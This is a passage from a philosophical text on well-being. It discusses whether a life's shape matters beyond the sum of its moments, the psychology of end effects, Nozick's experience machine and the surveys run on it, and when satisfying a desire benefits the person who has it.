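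Velleman's view relies heavily on the idea of meaning, but he says little about which meanings make a life better. Dorsey (2015) notes in *The Significance of a Life's Shape* that Velleman says only that a good life story is the story of a good life. We can't use that to find out which lives are good.

### Why moments might not add up

Velleman's more theoretical argument is that judgments of how well someone is doing at particular moments need not add up to the value of her life. Two people with the same assets and debts are equally well off financially, even if one is too ill to enjoy the money. Because the financial assessment leaves out how money interacts with health, we can't work out how well off someone is overall by adding her financial welfare to her physical welfare. Similarly, someone with red hair and a hot temper isn't doubly unusual if the two tend to go together. Velleman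 thinks that when we judge how someone is doing at a particular moment, we likewise ignore how the events of that moment interact with events at other times.

Velleman argues that what is good for a person at a moment is really good for her, even if it makes her life as a whole worse, so we shouldn't always ignore it when the two conflict. Her momentary welfare is not just a partial view of how she is doing, as her financial welfare is, because she can stop thinking about her finances but can't stop living one moment at a time. She is the subject of each moment as well as the protagonist of a whole life, and she has interests in both roles.

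An atomist can accept the comparison with money and still reject the conclusion. We know that money and health interact, because illness changes what a person can do with her money. But the atomist and Velleman disagree about whether welfare at thirty interacts with welfare at sixty. The argument shows only that the welfare in a life might not be the sum of the welfare in its moments, so Velleman still needs cases like the marriages to show that it isn't.

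Velleman's view implies that a cow can be well or badly off at a particular time, but that its life as a whole has no value for it and death cannot harm it. He accepts a weak resonance constraint, on which nothing can be good in itself for a creature that can't care about it. He assumes that a cow can't conceive of itself as existing over time, and so can't care about sequences of good and bad moments. He concludes that its moments don't add up to anything, not even zero. This is hard to accept, because a treatment that hurt a cow for a week would surely be worse for it than one that hurt it equally for an hour. Velleman could say that the week contains more moments at which the cow is badly off, and that there is a reason to prevent each of them. But then it is unclear why we can't combine those reasons into a judgment about the week.

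### Improvement, timing and redemption

Philosophers who prefer the uphill life explain its advantage in several ways. Glasgow thinks that gains in welfare are good in themselves, just as losses are bad in themselves. If Dora loses someone she loves, he says, the person's absence and her grief are bad for her, but it is also bad for her that she is so much worse off than before. Frances Kamm holds a similar view. In a passage Dorsey quotes, she reasons that a decline during life emphasizes how vulnerable we are, whereas if a life ends at its highest point, only death ends the good. The rule that adds half the change is a simple version of this kind of view.

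Michael Slote instead gives some parts of life more weight. He compares a politician who gains power late, after years out of office, with one who wins the same office young and then loses it for good. Slote thinks we naturally regard the first as more fortunate. He suggests that goods may count for more when they come later, and that the prime of life matters more than childhood or old age. These suggestions can give different results. If the prime is the third of our four periods and counts twice, the uphill life is ahead 26 to 24. But if the prime is the second and third periods, and both count twice, the two lives tie at 30.

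Velleman doubts that timing alone explains our reaction to the politicians. Suppose one of them knew only that his life would contain ten successful years, and could choose to have them in his thirties or his fifties. Velleman suspects the politician would be indifferent. He would care much more if he learned that the later decade would follow a long struggle and reward it, while the earlier one would precede a collapse. How the struggle ends also matters. If the politician wins the lottery and retires, he may be as well off from day to day as if he had won the election, but his years of effort turn out to have been unnecessary.

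Others agree with Velleman that later success can redeem earlier struggle, but locate the benefit differently. According to Raibley, Kauppinen thinks that a life is more meaningful when its accomplishments add up to success in larger worthwhile projects, and that this meaningfulness is good in itself. Portmore thinks that an achievement makes the earlier sacrifice less harmful. Raibley recalls A. C. Ewing's distinction between two ways that combining things can add value. The parts may keep their own values while the whole gains something extra, or the parts may themselves become more valuable. Suppose redemption is worth 3 in the uphill life. The first model adds 3 to the total of 20. The second could raise the first period from 2 to 5, making the levels 5, 4, 6 and 8. The life is worth 23 either way, but only the second model implies that later success changes how well off the person was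 in childhood.

### The slope as a sign

Dorsey thinks that an upward slope in a life is a sign of something valuable but has no value in itself. He contrasts O. J. Simpson's decline with the life of an imaginary J. O. Nospmis, who goes to prison young and later becomes a celebrated basketball coach. Dorsey thinks the slope would still indicate a difference between the two lives even if Simpson never dwelt on what he had lost and neither man had any preference about the shape of his life. It usually indicates whether someone's long-term projects succeeded. Those projects connect events across many years, so their value doesn't belong to any single moment.

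This is meant to explain why it sometimes doesn't matter whether things get better or worse over time. Dorsey describes a weekend on which he enjoys a football game on Friday, drinks too much, feels awful on Saturday and recovers only slightly on Sunday. On another weekend he starts with the hangover and ends with the game. Someone who thinks that improvement is good in itself should say that the second weekend is better, but Dorsey can't see why it would be. Glasgow accepts that it is better, so the example won't persuade everyone to reject the view. Dorsey also imagines two people who spend their whole lives attached to machines that stimulate pleasure. The pleasure gradually increases for one and decreases for the other, but the totals are equal. He finds it implausible that the order could matter to people whose lives contain nothing but this pleasure.

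Dorsey also compares two more ordinary lives, both from sport. Jack McKeon spent decades managing baseball teams and won the World Series in his seventies, while John Riggins had his greatest success in American football at thirty-three and later became a broadcaster. Even if McKeon's welfare rose over his life and Riggins's fell after his best years, Dorsey sees no reason to prefer McKeon's life on that account, because footballers usually peak early, managers often peak late, and both men succeeded at what they set out to do. Someone who thinks improvement makes a life better can reply that it is one advantage among many, and that we know too little about the two men to notice it. The pleasure machines are a better test because they differ only in this respect, but it is hard to know how far to trust our judgments about lives so unlike our own.

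### The atomist's replies

Atomists deny that the uphill life is better when both lives contain the same total of momentary welfare. They argue, among other things, that we find it hard to imagine the lives as described. A successful old woman can enjoy remembering how far she has come, while a ruined one may suffer from comparing her life with her youth. If we unconsciously include these feelings, we are imagining an uphill life with more momentary welfare than the downhill one. Velleman considers a version of this reply, that we assume the joys and miseries of maturity are more intense than those of childhood. He answers that people asked for their reasons would be more likely to say that a life that gets better is preferable to one that gets worse. But people's explanations of their preferences are often unreliable, and someone who had failed to imagine equal totals might well give that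 answer.

Atomists also suspect that we mistake a better story for a better life. This is less convincing, because a great man's ruin makes as good a story as a poor boy's success, as the popularity of tragedy suggests. *All's Well That Ends Well?* (Fletcher 2025) quotes Rosati's remark that many lives that make excellent stories are lives none of us would rationally want. If we were judging the lives as stories, it isn't clear why we would favour the uphill one. An atomist could reply that we want happy endings for characters we like, but that preference is already about what is good for the character.

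Dorsey discusses an example of Larry Temkin's that raises a problem for atomism. One life has welfare levels of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 in successive twenty-year periods, and another has the same levels in reverse. If the declining life ended at 12 instead of 10, its total would be 252 rather than 250, and anyone who simply added up the periods would have to call it the better life. An atomist can reply that such a small difference is hard to notice, but many people would prefer the improving life without hesitating.

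Dorsey tries to reconcile the importance of a life's shape with the view that a life's value is the sum of the values of its moments. He argues that if a moment's value can reflect how its events relate to events at other times, then the value of a successful project can already be included in the moments that make it up. Brown objects in *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life* that this is not enough, because such relations must also contribute nothing to the life's value in any other way.

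Brown then asks whether the equal totals in the uphill and downhill lives already include the value of these relations. If they don't, including it might raise the uphill levels from 2, 4, 6 and 8 to 3, 5, 7 and 8. The uphill total would then be 23, and the two lives would no longer have equal sums and different values. If the totals of 20 do include it, adding them up implies that the lives are equally good, which contradicts the judgment that Dorsey set out to explain. Brown acknowledges that Dorsey could say the lives are equal only before relations are taken into account. That seems a reasonable description of Dorsey's view, but it means that Dorsey and Velleman are explaining different judgments. Velleman claimed that two lives could differ in value even if the people living them were equally well off at every corresponding moment, with nothing left to add.

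### Short lives and worse beginnings

Fletcher accepts that the uphill life is better but rejects most explanations of why. He considers children with conditions that will end their lives very early. He says it seems better for such a life to improve than to decline, even though the child has had no time to redeem earlier struggles or reach the prime of life. His judgment conflicts with Dorsey's about the pleasure machines, since neither the child nor the person attached to the machine has long-term projects. Fletcher replies that the machines provide only pleasure, and that we would think differently if one life began in pain and the other ended in it.

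Fletcher's other objection is that we can make a life slope upward by making its beginning worse. In one example, you are near the end of a successful life and have lost all memory of its first half. An investigator phones with the "good news" that your early years were horrible, so your life improved. In another, a parent moves from a pleasant town to a dull one to give her child a slightly worse start, knowing that the effects will disappear by adulthood. If an upward slope makes a life better, the parent has at least some reason to move, but Fletcher thinks she has none.

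This objection is stronger against improvement than against redemption. Velleman could say that the dull town gives the child a worse start but nothing to overcome, and that later happiness doesn't redeem a boring childhood simply by following it. He would have more difficulty if the parent deliberately arranged a struggle for the child to overcome. Still, people choose demanding careers partly because they value overcoming difficulties, so it isn't obvious that a parent could never have a reason to arrange such a struggle.

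We can use the earlier rule to see how the objection applies to improvement. Suppose the pleasant town would give the child levels of 8, 8, 8 and 8, for a total of 32, and the dull town would give 5, 8, 8 and 8, for a total of 29. Half the improvement adds 1.5, so the dull life is worth 30.5 and the parent should stay where she is. But if we added twice the improvement, the dull life would be worth 35, and she should move.

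Glasgow suggests that we could prevent this result if the value of a slope were always less than the difference in value between the first and last moments. This restriction is much stricter than it would be if we compared twenty-year periods, because moments are so short. If moments last a second, the slope of an eighty-year life can never be worth more than the difference between one very good second and one very bad one. Almost any loss of welfare elsewhere would then outweigh it. If we let the slope be worth more, making someone's first few seconds miserable could be good for her. Fletcher thinks it would be a striking coincidence if slopes mattered but always too little to justify worsening a beginning, and this calculation supports him.

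### Giving extra weight to the end

Fletcher proposes that welfare at the end of a life counts for more than earlier welfare. The uphill life and the short life that improves are then better because they end well. On this view, making the beginning of a life worse does not make the life better. If the last period counts twice, for example, the child in the pleasant town has a life worth 40, and the child in the dull town has one worth 37.

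He supports this with cases about pain. Suppose you have to choose when you or someone you love will suffer an episode of excruciating pain, and you will immediately forget having chosen. Fletcher thinks you would rather it came in the middle of life than in the last moments. He also imagines two strangers in equal pain, one of whom is dying, and a single dose of painkiller. He thinks that one of them dying is at least enough reason to break the tie in that person's favour. An atomist might point out that pain in the middle of life is usually followed by relief, which is itself pleasant, whereas the dying person gets no relief. Fletcher asks us to assume no other relevant differences, but this one is easy to overlook.

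In one of Fletcher's cases, a dog's owner chooses between two vets. The first would give the dog a painful vaccination in mid-life, which it would immediately forget, and later a painless death. The second would give it a painless vaccination and a painful death. Fletcher thinks the owner has some reason to choose the first vet. If he is right, dogs have a lifetime welfare that depends on more than the sum of their welfare at each moment. On Velleman's view, a creature that couldn't conceive of its life as a whole would have no lifetime welfare at all.

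Fletcher also compares lives to novels, since a bad ending spoils a novel more than an equally bad chapter in the middle. He uses the same comparison to answer Dorsey's example of the weekends, by saying that we care much more about how a novel ends than about how each chapter ends. But a novel's ending matters partly because it resolves what came before. Fletcher thinks the end of a life may be as short as its last few hours of consciousness, and those hours often resolve nothing.

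The view implies that it can be better to miss some mildly good time at the end of life. If the last period counts twice, a life of three periods at welfare level 8 is worth 32, but adding a fourth period at level 2 reduces the total to 28. Fletcher accepts this kind of result. He thinks it can be better to die fully aware than to survive for a few more days with only basic sensory pleasure.

### Experiments on endings

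Psychologists have found that many people judge in a similar way. *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (Diener, Wirtz and Oishi, 2001) reports three studies of how the end of a life affects people's ratings of it. Participants rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly more highly than one that continued for some mildly pleasant years. The researchers call this the James Dean effect, after the actor who died at twenty-four. Participants also rated a terrible life as more desirable if it included some additional years that were only moderately bad, which the researchers named the Alexander Solzhenitsyn effect.

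Daniel Kahneman describes one of the designs in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Participants read about Jen, an imaginary woman who was extremely happy until she died instantly in a car accident, at either thirty or sixty. In other versions she lived five more years that were pleasant but less happy than the rest. Participants rated how desirable her life was and how much total happiness it contained. Doubling the length of her life made no difference to either rating, but adding the five pleasant years substantially lowered the rating of total happiness.

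Here is how four rules would rank lives like these, if the added years formed a fourth period:

| Rule | 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8, 8, 2 | −8, −8, −8 | −8, −8, −8, −2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add up the periods | 24 | 26 | −24 | −26 |
| Take the average | 8 | 6.5 | −8 | −6.5 |
| Add half the change from first to last | 24 | 23 | −24 | −23 |
| Count the last period twice | 32 | 28 | −32 | −28 |

Simple addition conflicts with the participants' ratings of both the happy and the terrible lives. Averaging fits both sets of ratings but ignores order, so these two effects alone don't show that people care about endings. To show that, we would need to compare ratings of lives with the same average but different endings.

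Kahneman had already found something similar with physical discomfort. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), he and three colleagues had 32 people put one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. Another trial began the same way with the other hand, but people kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the temperature rose to 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. Asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

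Kahneman's explanation is that people remember an experience by something like the average of its worst and last moments, and largely ignore how long it took. Suppose discomfort is 8 in each of the first two half-minutes and 6 in the third, which only the long trial includes. Total discomfort is 16 in the short trial and 22 in the long one, but the average of the worst and last moments is 8 in the short trial and 7 in the long one.

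Later work supports the general pattern. Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman (2003) randomly assigned 682 colonoscopy patients to an ordinary procedure or to one with a less painful interval added at the end, and those who had the longer procedure remembered it as less unpleasant. A meta-analysis by Balca Alaybek and colleagues (2022) found that peak and end together strongly predicted people's overall ratings of experiences, while duration barely predicted them. But the average of all the moments predicted the ratings about as well. The evidence that people neglect duration is therefore stronger than the evidence that they give special weight to endings.

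These results may not support the view that endings really matter more, because some of the participants' judgments are hard to defend. Adding pleasant years to Jen's life can't reduce the total happiness in it, so people who rated the total lower were apparently answering a different question from the one the researchers asked. They may have done the same when they rated how desirable her life was. And anyone who trusts the ratings about endings should explain why we shouldn't also trust the ones about duration, which imply that thirty more years of great happiness would have done nothing for Jen.

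Ratings of a whole period can also depend on who makes them. Wirtz, Chiu and Diener describe a study in which Asian American and European American participants gave similar average ratings to their experiences during a week. When they later rated the week as a whole, the European Americans rated it above the average of their own daily reports, but the Asian Americans did not. A simpler explanation than a real difference in how the week went is that the two groups summarized similar days differently, though the week as a whole may really have gone better for the European Americans.

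Holism is a poor defence of the choice to repeat the longer cold-water trial. A holist could reply that people who depart from the sum aren't necessarily making a mistake, because the value of a whole may not be a sum. But Velleman himself allows that a life with almost no narrative structure, such as one spent semiconscious and inactive, would be only as good as the sum of its moments, and ninety seconds with a hand in cold water presumably has no more structure than that. If people prefer a better ending even there, the same preference might explain why they favour uphill lives, even if those lives are no better. It couldn't explain a preference between the two marriages, because both lives contain the same levels of welfare in the same order and so end equally happily.

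## Whether something never experienced can make a life worse

In "Death" (1970), Thomas Nagel describes a man whose friends betray, ridicule and despise him while treating him politely to his face. Nagel thinks this is a misfortune for the man, even though he never finds out and never suffers for it. In his view, discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed. Those who believe that what we don't know can't hurt us must deny that the man is unfortunate, and they have to explain the badness of betrayal by the unhappiness of discovering it.

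If Nagel is right that the betrayal harms the man without affecting his experience, then the experience requirement and simple hedonism are both false. But subject-internalism might still be true, since Nagel doesn't say what the man would have been like with loyal friends. They might have given him better advice, for example, and so changed what he believed. To test subject-internalism, we have to compare him with a second man who is exactly like him at every moment but whose friends are loyal.

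Kagan's example of the deceived businessman compares two lives. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* recounts, we first imagine a businessman who is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues and community respect him. We then imagine a life with exactly the same experiences, but in which everyone is deceiving him for personal gain. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good, but most of us think the first is better.

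Since the deceivers do affect the businessman's experience, this judgment is compatible with the literal experience requirement, but not with the stronger claim that lives that feel the same are equally good. If he is also physically the same in both lives, the judgment also conflicts with subject-internalism. Truth-adjusted hedonism, which discounts pleasure in what is false, can accept the judgment.

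In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) asks whether you would spend your life floating in a tank while electrodes gave you the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend. You would choose the experiences in advance and, once inside, believe they were real. He expects us to refuse, and concludes that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside.

But a body in a tank is different from one that climbs mountains, so a subject-internalist who thinks physical strength is good in itself can also object to the tank. Nozick refuses partly because we want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks there is no answer to whether someone who has been in the tank for years is brave, kind or witty. If those are inner traits, a subject-internalist can accept this reason too. Nozick therefore imagines a transformation machine that would first turn us into whatever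 sort of person we wanted to be, and he thinks we still wouldn't plug into the experience machine. His other reasons are about our relation to the world: we want to do things, not just seem to do them, and we want contact with a reality that people didn't make.

| Case | False if the usual verdict is right | Can still be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Nagel's betrayed man** | Simple hedonism and the experience requirement | Subject-internalism, unless we add a duplicate with loyal friends |
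| **Kagan's businessman** | Simple hedonism and the claim that lives that feel the same are equally good | The literal experience requirement, and subject-internalism if his body differs between the lives |
| **Nozick's machine** | Simple hedonism and other views on which only experience matters | Subject-internalist views that value the body or character |

In 1989 Nozick added an example much closer to the case of Ann and Bea. He says we wouldn't wish our children a life of great satisfaction in which critics only pretended to admire their art, their partners were secretly unfaithful and their own children secretly detested them.

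### Why people refuse the machine

For decades, many philosophers thought the experience machine refuted hedonism, or every theory on which only mental states matter. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013) lists more than two dozen authors who stated or implied this. The usual argument is that most people would refuse to plug in, so they value contact with reality, and therefore this contact is good for them.

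However, people can refuse the machine for someone else's sake. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of Weijers's participants said they had responsibilities to others. Philosophers in Löhr's (2018) study, *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, mentioned husbands, children and girlfriends. Nozick had tried to exclude such reasons by stipulating that everyone else can plug in too, but people told to ignore their obligations may still consider them.

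Other people worry that the machine will break down or that its pleasures will fall short, though Nozick stipulates that it works. Bramble worries that the machine would have to alter its users so much that it replaced them with someone else, so plugging in would be a kind of death. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this worry, too, as a failure to accept the example's terms, since Nozick's question assumes that you survive.

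When Weijers gave Nozick's original experience machine scenario to 79 students, 66 preferred reality, but about a third of those 66 gave reasons that ignored the scenario's stipulations. Without those answers, roughly 44 students still refused the machine and 13 accepted it, so misunderstanding explains only part of the refusal. Philosophers don't seem to be much better than other people at imagining the scenario as described. Löhr found failures of imagination in 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 percent of the laypeople who did.

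Someone who refuses to plug into the experience machine because she values reality may still be wrong that contact with reality is good for her. Desire theorists can say the machine would be bad for her because it would frustrate her desire for real contact with the world. But they also have to say it might be good for the minority who would happily plug in. Nozick rejects this explanation. He thinks contact with reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important.

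### Reversing the choice

People may also refuse because they prefer what they are used to. Adam Kolber suggested in 1994 testing this by asking people to imagine they were already in the machine. In a 2010 study, Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that their lives so far had taken place in a machine and that they could now leave. He told one group nothing about their real lives, another that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54 percent of the first group chose reality, compared with 13 percent of the prisoners and 50 percent of the millionaires.

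De Brigard concluded that people care more about keeping the life they know than about whether it is real. But each group had only about 24 students, so the difference between 54 and 50 percent is a single student. The often-quoted figure of 13 percent comes from the prison version, in which reality was also much less pleasant. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, adds that the reversed cases don't remove the bias towards the familiar, because life in the machine is now the familiar option. And if life in Monaco would be more enjoyable, hedonism implies that the students should leave the machine, so those who stayed weren't following hedonism either.

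*There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019) describes a different explanation, which Basil Smith gave in 2011. On Smith's account, anyone who leaves the machine loses the friends and home she has known, and it is rational to want to keep them. It is unclear how much this explanation favors inner-state views, because someone who stays for her simulated friends may value the experience of their company, or she may still think of them as real.

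Weijers tried to make the choice fairer in a survey of first-year philosophy and marketing students, each of whom read one of seven scenarios. Removing distracting features from Nozick's description increased the share favoring the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking students about a stranger instead of themselves added another 12 points. In the final version, the stranger had already spent half his life in a machine, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences had happened there. This added a further 12 points, and a small majority now favored the machine.

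In two online tests that Weijers reported in 2019, American adults were asked what would be best for themselves, ignoring any effects on others. Both tests described life in the machine as vastly more enjoyable than ordinary life. In the second, all the participant's family and friends had already entered machines of their own.

| Scenario | Participants | Favored the machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
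| De Brigard: already in a machine, no details about reality | About 24 students | 46% |
| De Brigard: already in a machine, really in prison | 24 students | 87% |
| De Brigard: already in a machine, really a millionaire | About 24 students | 50% |
| Weijers: Nozick's original | 79 students | 16% |
| Weijers: Boris, half his life in a machine | About 80 students | 55% |
| Weijers: online, ordinary version | 140 adults | 42% |
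| Weijers: online, family and friends already in machines | 101 adults | 68% |

Weijers concludes that reality matters less to us than people do. But the machine simulated the participants' families in both online tests, and the main difference was whether their real families were still outside. Many people may have refused in the first version because they wanted real relationships, which subject-internalists say can't benefit us in themselves. A hedonist could reply that life outside would also be lonelier in the second version, and therefore less pleasant. We can't tell which explanation is right, because the availability of real relationships and the pleasantness of life outside both change between the two versions.

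The studies do show that refusing the machine is a poor measure of how much people value reality, since changes that shouldn't matter alter the results considerably. But they don't show that people are hedonists. Even in Boris's case, where the wording was designed to remove irrelevant reasons for choosing a real life, nearly half the students chose it over a far more enjoyable one. Weijers himself thinks this result isn't strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter.

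Choosing the machine isn't strong evidence for hedonism either. Rowland points out that someone can value reality but value great pleasure more. Suppose Boris would get 100 units of pleasure in the machine and 50 in reality, and contact with reality is worth another 20. The real life would then be worth 70 and the machine life 100, so he should choose the machine even though hedonism is false.

In a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), 29 percent of participants accepted the experience machine, but 53 percent accepted an "experience pill", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The pill changes how people feel without changing what they perceive, so someone who takes it can still have real friends and write real books. The result suggests that many people who refuse the machine don't object to artificial pleasure as such, but it doesn't show whether they would be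 content with an undetected illusion.

De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, again appeals to the bias towards the familiar and adds that people may refuse the machine because they dislike risk. He also points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment. But these users know that the world is virtual and meet many real people there, whereas Bea does neither. Nozick had already suggested that a machine might be less objectionable if everyone shared the same illusion, but he still objected to it.

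### Lin's comparison

Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, proposes that we stop asking who would plug in and compare how well off two people are. Suppose A and B have lives that feel exactly the same from beginning to end, but B spends his in an experience machine. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, set out the argument as follows:

1. A is higher in welfare than B.
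2. If hedonism is true, A is not higher in welfare than B.
3. Therefore hedonism is false.

They add that nobody cares about B or depends on him, so he hasn't abandoned anyone. Since B isn't making a choice, he can't be choosing out of duty, fear or habit. The two lives contain the same pleasure, so nobody can prefer B's life because it is more enjoyable. Hooker uses the same method to decide what belongs on his list of goods. He compares two lives that are as similar as possible except that one contains more of a possible good, such as achievement. If the life with more of it seems better, he still asks whether the good itself best explains why.

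Lin thinks the comparison gives us some reason to reject hedonism but doesn't decisively refute it. A walks around while B floats in a tank, so the comparison doesn't refute subject-internalism either, unless we make the two men physical duplicates like Ann and Bea.

Rowland tested a similar comparison on 81 people recruited online. In this version, Boris would be equally happy in either life and the machine would never break down. When asked which life would be best for Boris himself, 73 people chose the real life and 8 chose the machine. Seven of those eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more enjoyable.

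The survey didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, the answer a hedonist would want to give. Rowland replies that participants also explained their answers, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference. Most said that reality matters in itself. These explanations support Rowland's interpretation, though people can be wrong about why they made a judgment.

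Another objection, which Weijers and Nicholls call the freebie problem, is that Boris gives up nothing for reality. Suppose you are 95 percent sure that only experience matters, but think that if you are wrong, contact with reality is worth 20 units. If each life contains 100 units of pleasure, the expected value is 100 for the machine life and 100 + 0.05 × 20 = 101 for the real life. Reality is therefore the better choice even if you are nearly certain that hedonism is true.

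This problem is more serious for Rowland's survey than for Lin's argument. Rowland asked what Boris should choose, whereas Lin asks which life contains more welfare. Someone who is 95 percent sure of hedonism should choose reality, but if we ask her which person is better off, she should say they are probably equal. However, people may not distinguish the two questions, particularly in a short survey.

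We could learn more if choosing reality meant giving up some pleasure. In the example, you should give up no more than one unit of pleasure for it. If people who accepted the terms of the case would give up 30, a slight doubt about hedonism wouldn't explain their choice. Many of the students given Weijers's scenario seem to have sacrificed a lot of pleasure on Boris's behalf, but we can't tell from their answers the most they would have given up.

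### Whether people think welfare is in the head

Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, studied how people ordinarily use terms such as "happy", "doing well" and "good life". Their studies varied people's inner psychological condition and their outer circumstances. All the terms tested were far more sensitive to inner conditions than to outer ones. An inner-state theorist can fairly say that philosophers have exaggerated how much ordinary people care about circumstances they aren't aware of.

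But people's judgments about who is doing well would still conflict with subject-internalism if they depended even slightly on outer conditions. An earlier survey by Haybron suggests that some judgments do. *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* describes the survey's main character as a man who believes his life is going well when it is going catastrophically badly. Participants said he was happy but lacked well-being. Haybron's own summary, *The Folk Concept(s) of Happiness*, describes the work as informal and in need of larger samples. The example is also extreme, so it may tell us little about someone like Bea, whose life is going well apart from the letters.

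### Explaining the judgments away

Even if most people think the deceived businessman is worse off, an inner-state theorist can reply, as Kagan suggests, that they are judging his life rather than him. We could test this by asking one group how well off he is, and another how well his life is going, both with and without the deception. The reply would gain support if deception lowered only the second rating. Haybron's early survey counts somewhat against it, because participants denied that the deluded man had well-being, which sounds like a judgment about the man.

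People do distinguish a good life from a happy one. In *The Folk Concept of the Good Life* (Kneer and Haybron 2023), participants read stories about people who mistreated outsiders with their society's approval. A large majority judged that bad character made a life much less good, but it didn't affect their judgments of happiness. Kagan's argument, however, requires people to make a similar distinction about victims of deception, and these stories were about wrongdoers.

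The same result gives some support to a different explanation by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer. They think we prefer the real life in comparisons like Lin's because, unlike the machine life, it contributes something to the world, which makes it morally better but not better for the person. Ann's books give pleasure to readers, while Bea's do not. We could test this by imagining that Bea's novel does as much good as Ann's because it moves her forger to become a great benefactor. The explanation would fail if people still judged Bea worse off, and would look much stronger if they now judged the women equally well off.

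Alternatively, we may be applying a useful rule where it no longer helps. People who care about friendship and achievement for their own sake are often happier than people who pursue pleasure directly. People might therefore learn to care whether their friends are real, and keep caring in the rare cases where false friends would be just as pleasant. Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) defends a version of this reply on which pleasure shapes all our desires, including those that seem to conflict with hedonism.

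Lin answers that even if this is how we came to have our desires, it doesn't follow that pleasure is the only thing good for us. Perhaps we have our values because they helped our ancestors reproduce, but nobody concludes that reproduction is the only good. A hedonist also has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't cast doubt on the badness of pain, since an aversion to pain is useful too. She might answer that we know pain is bad by feeling it rather than by following a rule. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that nothing else is bad.

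The useful-rule reply would be more convincing if people's judgments varied with how useful the rule had been to them. For example, people who had rarely suffered from being deceived might care less about undetected deception. The reply would be much weaker if they cared just as much, or if people still judged the businessman worse off after accepting that honesty would have brought him no extra pleasure.

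A simpler suggestion is that we don't fully imagine that nobody finds out. Deception usually has effects, so we may picture an awkward silence at dinner or a friend who lets something slip. Unlike the suggestion about rules, this one implies that people would change their minds if they imagined the case correctly. We could test it by asking people how likely the businessman was to learn the truth, and checking whether those who thought he never would still considered him worse off. We could also tell them that he had already died without learning it. Rowland's participants were less likely to make this mistake, because they read in the survey that Boris's life would be just as happy either way, but they may not have imagined it that way.

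Weijers notes that, in his experience, people who aren't trained philosophers answer confidently when asked whether an event they never experience in any way could make their lives worse. But their answer often contradicts what they say about being insulted behind their backs. Many philosophers trust the answer about the insult more, because an example gives people more to consider than a principle alone. An inner-state theorist can reply that the extra detail also misleads us, since it is hard to picture people laughing at someone without feeling that he has something to be upset about.

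## When a satisfied desire benefits the person who has it

Desire theorists can say that Nagel's betrayed man is worse off because he wants loyal friends and doesn't have them. They can also say that he is worse off during the years when his friends ridicule him, because he wants their loyalty during those years. It is harder to say when someone benefits if she wants a thing in one period and it happens in another. Suppose Ann spends her thirties wanting a film of her novel, loses all interest in films at forty, and is forty-two when the film comes out. If the film benefits her, is she better off in her thirties or at forty-two?

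The timing question is when something good for a person benefits her. Hedonists can easily answer that a pleasure benefits her while she feels it, and list theorists can similarly say that a friendship benefits her while she has the friend. The answer is less clear for a satisfied desire, which involves both the desire and its object, because each can begin and end without the other. Bramble could dismiss the question because he denies that anyone fares well or badly at a particular time, but desire theorists who think that people have good and bad years need an answer.

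### Six answers

*Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* (Choo 2025) compares six views. All six imply that someone who wants a thing exactly while she has it benefits during that time. The table shows what they imply when the desire and its object never overlap. Choo calls a desire past-directed when its object came earlier, and future-directed when its object comes later.

| View | Past-directed desire | Future-directed desire |
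| --- | --- | --- |
| Time of desire | Benefits while she has the desire | Benefits while she has the desire |
| Time of object | Benefits while the object obtains | Benefits while the object obtains |
| Later time | Benefits while she has the desire | Benefits while the object obtains |
| Fusion | Benefits at the two times taken together | Benefits at the two times taken together |
| Concurrentism | No benefit | No benefit |
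| No-future time of desire | Benefits while she has the desire | No benefit |

Dorsey defends the time-of-desire view. H. E. Baber defends the time-of-object view and accepts that, on this view, people can benefit at times when they don't exist. Lin proposed the later-time view, which he calls asymmetrism, but he claims only that it and concurrentism are the most plausible answers. Choo proposes the no-future view.

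Duncan Purves defends Fusion, the view that a person can benefit at a time made up of the period when she had the desire and the period when what she wanted was the case, without benefiting in either period alone. Similarly, a class that meets on Mondays and Fridays takes place at a time made up of both days. Choo finds this view puzzling because part of the class takes place on each day, so we would expect part of the benefit to fall in each period.

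### Helen and Gary

Choo tests the views with two cases. In the first, Helen loved singing karaoke with her friends at university but didn't care whether she sang well. After a few years she lost interest. At fifty she takes up singing again, seriously this time, and when she looks at old photographs she wants to have sung well on those evenings. She doesn't know whether she did, but she sang well.

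Choo thinks that having sung well in her youth is good for Helen at fifty, when she wants to have done so, rather than at the time, when she had no such desire. Singing well might also have brought her other things she wanted when she was young. To exclude those benefits, he holds her youth fixed and compares two versions of Helen at fifty, judging that the one who wants to have sung well is better off than the one who doesn't. He thinks this can be good for her even if she doesn't know it, because desire theorists usually accept that things we never find out about can benefit us.

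This comparison is less decisive than it looks, because only one of the two Helens cares about how she used to sing, and we may prefer her life because she is more absorbed in singing. A better comparison would give both Helens the desire to have sung well and vary only how well they sang thirty years ago, stipulating that the singing had no other effects. If neither ever learns how well she sang, is the one who sang well better off at fifty? Someone who thinks Ann is better off than Bea may say yes, but it is harder to be confident when the only difference is how a few evenings went long ago.

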